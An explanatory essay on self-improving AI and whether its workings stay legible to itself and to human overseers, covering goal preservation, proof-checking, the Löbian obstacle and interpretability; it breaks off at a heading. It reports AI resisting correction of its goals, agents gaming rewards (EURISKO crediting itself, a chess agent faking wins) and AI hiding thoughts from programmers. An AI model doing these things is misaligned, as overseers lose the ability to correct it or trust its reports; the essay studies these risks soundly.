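# Legibility of a self-improving AI to itself and to human overseers

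## What it means for an AI to be legible, and to whom

A self-improving AI is a computer system that changes its own code, design or weights (the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour) to become more capable, or builds a more capable new system. The resulting version, whether modified or new, is called its successor. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes that the idea stayed theoretical for over half a century and that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

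Legibility matters because someone or something has to judge each change a self-improving AI makes to itself. To keep its goals through a long chain of rewrites, the AI must verify every rewrite, which gives it a reason to keep its workings in a form it can check. Human overseers have to judge the same rewrites with different tools and much less time, so the form that suits the AI may not suit them.

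### Source code and weights

Early writing on self-improving AI described a program that edits its own source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a first, hand-designed system meant to improve itself by understanding and rewriting that code. According to the LessWrong wiki, a seed AI would also have to understand its own goal well enough to preserve it, so that its successor pursues the same goal. The same entry cautions that neural networks may have much more difficulty rewriting themselves than a program built for the purpose.

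The leading AI systems now consist of neural networks, whose weights nobody writes by hand. A training procedure called gradient descent starts with numbers that do nothing useful and repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the network's error on examples. For such systems, self-improvement means that an AI helps train the next model by writing the training software, producing data or running experiments. This already happens in part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) relays a report that Claude writes over 80% of the code its developer, Anthropic, adopts.

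A change to source code is much easier to judge than a change to a network's weights. Programmers write source code for other people to read. They name its parts, divide it into pieces with separate jobs and leave comments, and an edit shows up as a few changed lines. A training run can shift billions of weights at once, each by a little, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a list of the differences about what the network will now do. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network represents and computes by studying its internals. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. People can read that text, but this doesn't make the computation itself readable.

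Most practical systems mix the two materials. An AI agent usually consists of a model and a surrounding program, the scaffold or harness, which holds its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Chen and colleagues call the harness "externally inspectable and editable", and they include the agent among its possible editors. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), sorts the literature by whether a method changes the model or the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model changed will miss a rewritten scaffold. Reading only the scaffold would likewise miss a change to the model.

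One recent experiment falls between the two forms. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, gave a language model with 27 billion weights tools for inspecting those weights, and had it write short programs that alter them directly, without gradient descent. In each round the model answered mathematics problems and could compare its internal activity on those it got wrong and those it got right. A typical program computes the direction in which the two differ and removes that direction from some of the network's layers. The researchers kept an edit only if the edited model scored better on 500 problems hidden from the editing model. Over five rounds, accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li point out that a person can audit each stored program, since it is ordinary code. But the direction it removes is a long list of numbers, and the code doesn't show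 why removing it should help with mathematics.

### Three things people mean by "understanding"

Self-legibility is how well a system can inspect its own workings to verify a proposed change. Human legibility is how well a person with ordinary tools and limited time can follow the same workings and judge the change. Either can exist without the other. A payroll program cannot examine itself, but its maintainers can read every line of its code. An AI could conceivably keep track of millions of interlocking quantities in its own design that no person could hold in mind.

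The word "understanding" blurs matters further, because it covers three abilities that need not go together.

Reading means following why something works. A system is readable if a person can do this.

A system is checkable if it is possible to confirm that it has a stated property, even if nobody understands why the property holds. Checking requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program or successor is supposed to do. A check shows whether the system meets that specification, but not whether it has properties the specification leaves out.

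Predicting a system means saying in advance what it will do in a given case. Long experience with the system is often enough for that, but the ability to predict may bring little other understanding. Conitzer gives the example of an alien intelligence that might predict the outcome of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics and still be unable to conceive of the wheel. He suspects that people are in a similar position with quantum physics, where they can calculate results without having much feel for what those results make possible.

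### One small program, read and checked

A program of a few lines shows that it is possible to have one of these abilities without another. Computers store a whole number as a row of 0s and 1s, called bits, and a common task is to count the 1s in a row of 32. The number 951, for example, is 1110110111 in binary with 22 zeros in front, and it contains eight 1s.

The plain way to count them is a loop:

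```
count = 0
while n is not 0:
    count = count + (n & 1)
    n = n >> 1
```

Here `n & 1` picks out the last bit, and `n >> 1` shifts the bits one place to the right, so the next bit becomes the last. For 951, the loop makes ten passes and the count runs 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the code counts 1s.

Anderson (1997), in *Bit Twiddling Hacks*, a well-known collection of programmers' tricks, calls this the naive way, since it can take up to 32 passes. The method the collection recommends takes 12 operations whatever the number. Spread over four lines, it looks like this:

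```
n = n - ((n >> 1) & 0x55555555)
n = (n & 0x33333333) + ((n >> 2) & 0x33333333)
n = (n + (n >> 4)) & 0x0F0F0F0F
count = (n * 0x01010101) >> 24
```

The constants are ordinary numbers in base 16, and `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 in both operands. Even with that explained, the code doesn't look like counting, because it has no loop or running total and gets its answer from a multiplication. In *Cool list of bit twiddling hacks*, the programmer Brett Slatkin (2013) compares the routine with a short loop from a standard textbook. He reports that the loop made sense to him and calls the other version "insane".

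A person in that position can still find out whether the routine is correct. There are 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit inputs, few enough for a computer to run the routine and a plain bit count on all of them and compare the answers. Swords and Davis (2011), in *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems*, wrote a test that does this in 143 seconds. They also used an automatic theorem prover to show in 0.09 seconds that the two always agree, though they wrote that they "don't even know why this algorithm works". For the 64-bit version, the proof took 0.18 seconds, while exhaustive testing at the same rate would take about 19,000 years.

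Their first attempt at the proof failed because they had transcribed the routine incorrectly. They had used a multiplication that keeps numbers of any length, while the original keeps only 32 bits. The faulty version gave correct answers on the small inputs they tried, including 0, 1, 7 and 23, and someone who saw those answers might well have expected it to be right on other inputs too. The prover returned three inputs on which it was wrong.

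This kind of check does not require trusting the program that found the proof. The reference manual for Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, includes an example with a close variant of the routine, one that ends in shifts and additions instead of a multiplication. The specification is a 32-step loop. An outside program searches for a proof that the two versions agree, and Lean then reconstructs that proof in its own logic. Computer scientists call such a proof a certificate, meaning evidence, delivered with a program, that a simple, trusted checker can confirm. The proof establishes only that the fast version matches the loop, so a person still has to read the loop to be sure that it describes the right task.

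The routine also has a short explanation. In binary, 0x55555555 is 0101 repeated, 0x33333333 is 0011 repeated, and 0x0F0F0F0F is 00001111 repeated. These patterns are masks that divide the row into groups of two, four and eight bits.

The first line treats the number as sixteen pairs of bits. A pair with left bit *a* and right bit *b* has the value 2*a* + *b*. Shifting and masking isolates *a*, and subtracting it from that value leaves *a* + *b*, the number of 1s in the pair. The second line adds neighbouring pairs, so that each group of four bits holds its own count, and the third adds neighbouring groups of four, so that each byte does. For 951, the upper sixteen bits stay at zero and the lower sixteen change as follows.

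| Stage | Lower sixteen bits | Count in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 00 00 11 10 11 01 11 | (the number itself) |
| After line 1 | 00 00 00 10 01 10 01 10 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| After line 2 | 0000 0010 0011 0011 | 0, 2, 3, 3 |
| After line 3 | 00000010 00000110 | 2, 6 |

The four byte counts left to add are 0, 0, 2 and 6. Multiplying by 0x01010101 adds four copies of the number, shifted left by 0, 8, 16 and 24 places. In the top byte, all four counts line up and sum to 8. The final right shift by 24 places moves that byte to the bottom and discards the lower bytes.

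This explains why the faulty version fails. The shifted copies extend past the left edge of the 32 bits. The original discards the overflow, but a multiplication without a length limit keeps it, and the last shift then brings it down along with the answer. For 951, the result would be 520. The small inputs passed because each fits in the lowest byte, so nothing overflows. A reader who has followed the steps can also work out which number lengths the method can handle. It works for 128-bit numbers, as Anderson states, but would fail at 256 bits, because a row of 256 ones has a count too large for a single byte. Someone who had only checked the 32-bit version would need a new check to learn either fact.

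So the same four lines can be opaque to a person at first, then checked but still opaque once the person has a proof, and then readable once the person has an explanation. This example is an easy one, though, because the routine has 12 operations and a specification that fits in a sentence. A large neural network has billions of weights, and nobody has yet written an exact specification of "pursues the same goals as its predecessor".

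### The question and four answers to it

Even if a self-improving AI keeps its own workings in a form it can check, people may not be able to read them. Conitzer asks a related question about AI that improves itself far beyond the present level. It might still reason "in terms that we can understand", or it might conceive of the world so differently that people could not even give it useful feedback. He is not sure that anyone has thought much about this.

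There are four main answers. The first is that people could read what the machine can read, because the order that lets a design's maker verify it also makes it possible to explain. The second is that the machine would understand itself in terms that people cannot follow, however clear those terms were to it. The third is that a system can improve itself without understanding itself, by trying changes and keeping the ones that perform better. The fourth is that people can check what they cannot read, as Swords and Davis did with the bit count, and that oversight can rely on such checks.

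## The argument that a goal-preserving AI keeps itself checkable

All four answers respond to the argument that a self-improving AI has a reason to stay checkable. That argument has five steps:

1. The system has goals, and it can foresee some of the effects of its actions.
2. A successor with different goals would serve the present goals badly.
3. So the system has a reason to look for evidence, before it accepts a rewrite, that the successor will keep its goals.
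4. This evidence is cheaper to get when the system's workings, and above all its goals, are explicit.
5. So the system has an instrumental reason to keep itself and its successors checkable.

An instrumental reason comes from some further goal, as when a person who drives to work has a reason to keep the car in repair. The argument doesn't depend on what the goals are, so it applies to a chess program as much as to a system that runs a hospital. Writers on the subject often say that such a system "wants" something, usually meaning only that it acts in ways that tend to bring that thing about.

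### Why a self-improving system would make its goals explicit

Most of the argument comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he asked whether designers can be sure that a system will still behave as they intended after many generations of self-improvement. He answered that self-improvement pushes systems toward a common structure, which he took from John von Neumann's work in economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described "drives", tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for its desirability.

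Omohundro made this argument in a ten-minute talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). When a system improves one of its algorithms, it performs better from then on, which makes the change very valuable to it. But a change that subtly alters its goals also lasts, and the system would behave badly by its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concluded that such systems will want to understand themselves in detail before "getting in there and mucking around".

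The same foresight gives a system a reason to spell out its goals. Designers may at first leave these goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that can reason about its future will realise that later versions will also modify themselves and can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear.

Omohundro's second reason for expecting explicit goals was that inconsistent goals waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Competitors and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. A system that examines its own design can look for all of them, and if it removes them all, it will behave as though it had a single consistent utility function.

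He allowed three exceptions to the rule that systems protect their utility functions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, in which case changing the copy could be the best way to satisfy it. A very large function might take so many resources to store that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. And a system in a conflict might add retaliation to its goals and show the new function to its opponent as a deterrent. The last case gives a system a reason to be legible to someone else, since an opponent who can't read the threat won't be deterred by it.

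Omohundro's reasoning only partly supports the fourth step. It gives a system a reason to make its goals explicit, but the rest of the system's workings could remain hard to understand. Chip design is the usual model for the rest.

### Chip verification as a model

In a draft of a book chapter on AI as a global risk, published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that being able to change one's goals doesn't give one a motive to do so. He was answering the common objection that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI, because a powerful enough AI could edit its own code and remove any constraint. As an example, he says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

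That leaves the possibility of a mistake, which chip designers also face. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its makers can't patch it after they sell it, so engineers prove that the design is correct. A person picks the next intermediate result to prove, a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. People are good at finding a route to a proof but would miss errors in one with ten billion steps. Automatic provers have too many possible routes to search on their own. The simple checker can't find proofs, but it is as reliable on the last step as on the first. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine these abilities when it modifies its own code, as one way to "remain knowably stable in its goals". He did not work this out in detail.

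An earlier passage in the same chapter supports the fourth step better. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies. Engineers can still make chips that multiply because they don't have to deal with every possible program and deliberately use designs they can understand. Similarly, a self-improving AI couldn't verify an arbitrary successor, but it could restrict itself to successors it had designed with verification in mind.

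I think that is the best support the fourth step has, and it still falls short of showing that the system will stay checkable.

The fifth step gives the system a reason to keep itself checkable, but a large enough gain in speed or capability could outweigh that reason. Goals also still lack an exact specification, unlike multiplication.

### Which agents preserve their goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalize the argument about goal preservation mathematically and find that it holds for only some agents.

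At every step in this model, an agent picks an action in the world and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or utility function that it will have at the next step. It can make any modification. To compare its options, it adds up the utility it expects at each future step, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

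An agent can compute this total using the utility function it has now or the one it will have in the future. It can also assume that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, or account for the fact that a modified policy will choose them.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it expects to act | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
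| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1.

A hedonistic agent gives that command because, with γ at 0.9, a future in which every step scores 1 is worth 10, and no way of playing chess can beat that. An ignorant agent predicts that it will go on playing as before whether or not it gives the command, so it sees no difference between the two options and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts that, after the command, its future self would no longer care which moves it made. It scores that future with its present utility function,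 which rewards wins. The total is low, so it doesn't give the command.

By a general theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Adopting a policy that would do worse in some situation that might arise lowers the expected total utility, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it.

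So the second step of the argument must also assume that the system foresees how a modification will affect its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goals. Omohundro's claim about almost all systems is too broad if many systems lack either feature. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to optimise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

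The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect it, and Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Getting this knowledge is the hard part for a real system, and self-legibility would provide it. The theorem shows why a realistic agent with this knowledge would use it well.

Goal preservation also creates problems for people. If the designers get the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if either would lower its expected total utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess player could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

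### How reliable each check has to be

A long series of rewrites can destroy an AI's goals even if each rewrite is fairly safe. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of changing the goals, they survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, that probability falls just below 50% after 693 rewrites and to about 37% after 1,000.

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that an AI may need to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one. For a 99% chance of doing so, each change could have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of being catastrophic.

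| Chance of failure per rewrite | Goals survive 100 rewrites | 1,000 rewrites | 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Testing alone can hardly establish a failure rate that low. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 rewrite in 100 million fails, an AI would need about 300 million trial rewrites without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites. A proof is attractive by comparison because it covers every case at once.

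The formula makes strong assumptions, however. One is independence, which means that a failure at one rewrite doesn't change the probability of failure at the others. If the same hidden flaw in the checking method instead decided every case, the goals would change either at the first rewrite or never, and the chance of surviving all thousand would be 99.9%. A mistake in the specification could be such a flaw, since a proof would miss it each time.

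The formula also keeps *p* constant. If each successor were better at checking and *p* halved with every rewrite, starting from 0.001, the goals would have about a 99.8% chance of surviving an endless series of rewrites. If designs became complicated faster than checking improved, *p* would rise and the goals would be less likely to survive than the table shows.

Finally, the formula treats every failure as permanent. This fits a successor that has taken over with different goals, since it has the same reason to protect them as its parent had to protect the old ones. A parent that stayed in charge, however, might notice a bad rewrite and undo it. Nobody knows what *p* would be for a real system, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how quickly small risks add up.

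### What has to be legible when the successor is smarter

A parent AI cannot check a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do and seeing whether the parent approves. If the parent could work out all of the successor's choices in advance, it could make those choices itself and would have little need for the successor.

Fallenstein and Soares take up this problem in *Vingean Reflection*, a report announced in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. They ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people can't foresee in detail what smarter minds will do. Since the agent can't check its successor's actions one by one, it has to judge the successor's design in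 the abstract.

People make judgments like this all the time. Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport with a friend who is driving, in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn his friend will make, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport, because he knows where his friend is trying to go.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how the same idea could work with a machine. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that nobody could tell just by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win. But an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

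Such a program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A programmer can make the search faster without changing the scoring, and anyone comparing the two versions can see that the aim hasn't changed. If the programmer accidentally swapped a plus for a minus in the scoring, the program would search for ways to lose. Someone reading the scoring code could find the mistake without predicting any of the program's moves.

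A parent AI would therefore need to inspect a few general features of a smarter successor before approving it, but would not need to be able to read its individual plans. It would need to know how the successor ranks outcomes, whether it chooses the actions it expects to rank highest, and whether it forms those expectations reliably. It would also need to know how the successor will decide on its own successors, or the protection would end after one generation.

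Yudkowsky and colleagues think guarantees about these features may be possible, because code runs on a chip that behaves almost perfectly predictably. Results in the outside world can't be guaranteed, but an agent whose tactic fails can learn from the failure and try again. After a bad rewrite of its own code, the agent may no longer try to achieve its original goal.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even a parent that has its successor's complete design faces a logical difficulty in approving it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors much like themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The paper finds that a theorem of mathematical logic obstructs the most straightforward way to build such an agent.

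Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good, meaning that it serves the agent's goal. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules. T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, so it can also describe its own proofs, because proofs can be encoded as numbers. The notation □φ means "T proves φ". The agent now considers building a smarter successor with the same goal, formal system and rule for acting.

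1. The parent knows the successor's rule. It can therefore prove that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is good.
2. The parent can't foresee which actions the successor will find, so it can't prove in advance that each of them is good.
3. To approve the successor anyway, it needs a general principle that whatever T proves to be good really is good. In symbols, it needs □φ → φ for every φ of the form "*b* is good".
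4. The parent relies only on what it can prove in T, so T itself would have to prove this principle.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.

If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be useless for choosing actions. If T is sound, it can prove the principle only for actions it already proves to be good, but the parent needed the principle for actions it couldn't examine. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

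The theorem has a short proof. Assume T proves □φ → φ. A standard construction gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or in words, "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ → φ, because the two statements are equivalent. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ as well, and from these two results it proves φ. This argument can itself be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, therefore □ψ, and therefore φ.

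This limits what self-legibility can achieve. The parent in the example can read every line of its successor's code and knows all its axioms, but it still can't use its own standard to prove that the standard is trustworthy. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the missing element as trust, meaning a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

Of several partial ways around the obstacle, the simplest is for the successor to use a weaker system. A parent can add to T an axiom stating that T is trustworthy, reason in the stronger system and approve a successor that uses plain T. But each generation then loses some logical strength. An AI that planned a million rewrites would have to start with a million such axioms and would eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave constructions that avoid this, including an endless descending series of systems in which each can prove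 the next trustworthy. They regarded these as only a partial solution to the underlying problem.

Another proposal is for the parent to approve any successor that keeps the same proof-checking rule, without first proving that the rule leads to good actions. People use proof checkers such as Lean in a similar way, since they don't insist that Lean first prove its own logic sound. The drawback is that the successors can't replace the checker's logic, even with a better one, and an error in it would pass down through all of them.

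The third way is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can think its successor's conclusions are very likely true without claiming to have proved it. Armstrong's observation doesn't show that these agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These results suggest that the obstacle is more a problem for agents that insist on proof than a barrier to self-improvement in general. But when trust falls short of certainty, the small chance of error at each step again compounds over many successors.

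### Would an AI that cannot verify its successor refuse to build one?

A system that needs evidence before it accepts a rewrite should refuse the rewrite if it can't get that evidence. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws this conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that if people have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, because it may pursue different goals, then an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor.

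An AI's objective function, the formula that scored it during training, is code that the AI could copy into its successor. This seems to give it an advantage over people here, but Salib argues that copying the objective wouldn't help. One reason is that the objective may refer to whichever system holds it. If it rewards each system only for the paperclips that system makes, the successor would be a more capable competitor.

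The second, more serious reason is that training can give a system goals that differ from its objective function, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

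Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that has learned in this way to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the objective function but a failure by the first AI's actual goals. To pass on those goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of weights and interpret them, which is the same problem human researchers face.

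Omohundro's account has the same difficulty. He expected a system to make its implicit goals explicit, but the system has to be able to read those goals before it can write them down.

Salib predicts that AIs will learn to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can align a successor with their own goals. If so, progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition may not hold, because developers can train a more capable model without the current one's consent. Salib also excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals.

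Even a system that could choose might not refuse every improvement, because some carry much less risk to its goals than retraining does. Salib considers two of these, running on faster hardware and running many copies, and finds both limited. He calls better hardware relatively low-risk, though he thinks a much faster system might develop new priorities. Exact copies would have identical goals, but they might compete if each copy's goals referred to itself, and a large group of copies might behave in ways that none of its members intended. A system could also edit the program around its model without changing the weights. None of these changes is certain to be safe, but a system that weighed risks against benefits might accept them.

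Competition weakens the case for refusal further. Suppose a rewrite has a 10% chance of producing a successor with the wrong goals, and a system that declines it has a 50% chance of losing its place to a rival with unrelated goals. If the system cares only about whether something with its goals ends up in control, the rewrite is the better choice. Salib replies that AIs might coordinate to avoid such a race, for example by showing one another their code. He concedes in a footnote that they would need to understand the relevant parts of that code, which may itself be a hard interpretability problem.

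The complexity of the goals could also matter. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe human values as extremely complicated and not visible at a glance. An AI with a simple goal might find it easier to specify that goal exactly for its successor, and so might start improving itself while people were still trying to specify their own values. But a simple specification solves only part of the problem, since the AI in the experiment had the very simple objective of opening chests and still learned to collect keys.

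## The view that people could read what the machine can read

Salib's paperclip-making AI can't pass on its goals because training has left them somewhere among billions of weights. Yudkowsky's early plans for a seed AI avoid this problem by giving the system a description of its own design from the start. If the system keeps that description accurate for its own use, people might be able to read it too. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, has made a similar case for neural networks, which have no such description.

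### A design that comes with its reasons

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length design for an AI that would keep benefiting people however much it improved itself. A mature system could change any part of its own code, so no feature would survive just because a programmer had put it there. Yudkowsky wrote that to last through repeated rewrites, "a design feature must be described in the AI's self-image", meaning the AI's model of its own design. Otherwise the AI might accidentally destroy the feature while changing something else.

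The AI would also need a reason to keep the feature, or it might delete the feature as dead code. Yudkowsky expected the first reasons to be as brief as "This is a good idea because the programmers say so", with the AI or the programmers filling them in later. A patch with no real explanation wouldn't last, because the AI would eventually spot the flaw. If a feature had a good explanation, the AI could restore it even after it was deleted. For example, if someone replaced a fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI would notice and switch back, or reinvent the fast one if it had lost it.

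In Yudkowsky's design, every feature worth keeping needs an entry describing its purpose. This goes further than Omohundro's later argument, which only gives a system a reason to make its goals explicit.

Such entries could help human readers as well as the next version of the AI. A successor with a different design can't rely on everything its parent took for granted, so the parent has to spell some of it out, much as it would for an outsider. For example, if an AI had written the bit-counting routine and wanted its successors to be able to adapt it, it would need to note that the multiplication must discard everything beyond 32 bits. That note would also have warned Swords and Davis about the mistake they made when they copied the routine. Since programmers write the first entries, the notes also start out in a language that people know.

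Yudkowsky also expected the mind to have separate parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes general intelligence as a system of specialised, interdependent processes, with five levels from code up to deliberation. *Creating Friendly AI* argues for a modular design on grounds of efficiency. An AI can change one module and test how well it does its job, which takes much less work than running the whole mind through a full set of problems. Natural selection can't do this, since it can't try ten livers in one body and keep the best. A person reviewing the design can also take one module at a time. If they can't follow a module, they can at least find out what it has to provide to the others.

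In an early case, people were able to read a change that a program had made to itself. Yudkowsky quotes Douglas Lenat's 1983 account of EURISKO, a program that wrote its own rules of thumb and could modify its own code. EURISKO quickly gave one new rule nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat's team examined the rule and at first couldn't see what made it so good. When they watched it run, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The team could understand the rule, but it took them some effort, even though it was a single rule in a program they had written themselves.

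### A reason to write for people

Notes for a successor might help people only by luck. Yudkowsky wanted something more dependable, and proposed that the AI follow a rule: "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." He thought a young AI could understand the reason for this rule by itself. Programmers can correct its mistakes only if they have an accurate picture of it, so an AI that wants its mistakes corrected has a reason to keep that picture accurate. It could then extend the rule to cases nobody had listed, such as presenting accurate data in a misleading format.

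He also suggested logging a "human-readable version of the AI's stream of consciousness" in storage that the AI can't alter. If the AI ever planned to hide something, the log would contain the plan before the AI could carry it out.

This argument applies only to an AI that accepts human correction. An agent that protects its present goals no matter what has a reason to write clear notes for its successor, but not to show them to anyone who might change those goals. Yudkowsky also justified the rule on the grounds that the programmers have better judgment than the AI, a reason that weakens as the AI's judgment improves.

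In a table of assumptions, Yudkowsky classed "human-observable cognition" as one that a cautious designer should avoid. The cautious alternative was to assume that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. Another cautious assumption in the table was that the AI understands its own goal system. Together, these two cautious assumptions describe an AI that is legible to itself but opaque to people, and Yudkowsky wanted designers to be ready for one.

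Calling the log a "human-readable version" of a stream of thought implies that people may not be able to read the original, so something has to translate it.

### Pope's argument for learned networks

Pope argued that a neural network already contains the translator people would need to read it. He was commenting on a post by the AI writer Jacob Cannell, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*. Cannell (2021) predicted that networks would soon learn to redesign their own architecture and learning algorithms, and that "interpretability will fail" as a likely result. Pope replied that such systems might be easier to interpret than the networks of the time.

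Pope began with how the parts of a network depend on one another. If one part detects trees using the results of another that detects leaves, the leaf detector has to deliver those results in a form the tree detector can use. While the network is learning, what the tree detector requires also has to be able to change the leaf detector, so that the two improve together. Gradient descent does this now, and Pope argued that any method a network learned to use instead would have to do it too.

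A system with more varied and widely distributed parts has more to gain from a common format. Pope therefore expected networks to learn representations "maximally interpretable to other parts of the network", and this tendency to grow stronger as systems redesigned themselves.

A language model takes in and produces human language, so it must have components that convert between words and its internal format. If the network uses the same format throughout, its output component should work on a representation taken from any point inside it. People could then read the network's intermediate results using a component it already has.

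### The logit lens

Pope's main evidence was the logit lens, a technique that does almost exactly this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in 2020.

Most language models are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state:

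hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of numbers, W, which contains a column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the same conversion early:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[hₗ] W

A toy model without LayerNorm, the rescaling step, shows how the lens works. Its hidden state has two numbers, and its vocabulary has three words: "Paris" (3, 1), "London" (3, −1) and "cheese" (−2, 0). The lens scores a word by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the hidden state and adding the results. The model is completing "The capital of France is".

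| Hidden state | Paris | London | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1: (1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| After layer 2: (1, 1) | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

Halfway through the layers, the lens shows that capital cities are likely answers, but no single city stands out yet. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, predictions read this way move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. For example, when the next word was "autoregressive" and the model had seen only "aut", an early prediction would have completed the word as "autoreceptor".

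Pope also cited *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which found neurons that store facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The researchers subtracted the model's input code for "Paris" from the stored values and added the code for "London", after which the model tended to name London as the capital. The technique didn't always work, but Pope thought such successes would be very hard to explain if a network's performance were unrelated to its interpretability.

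### How far the shared format extends

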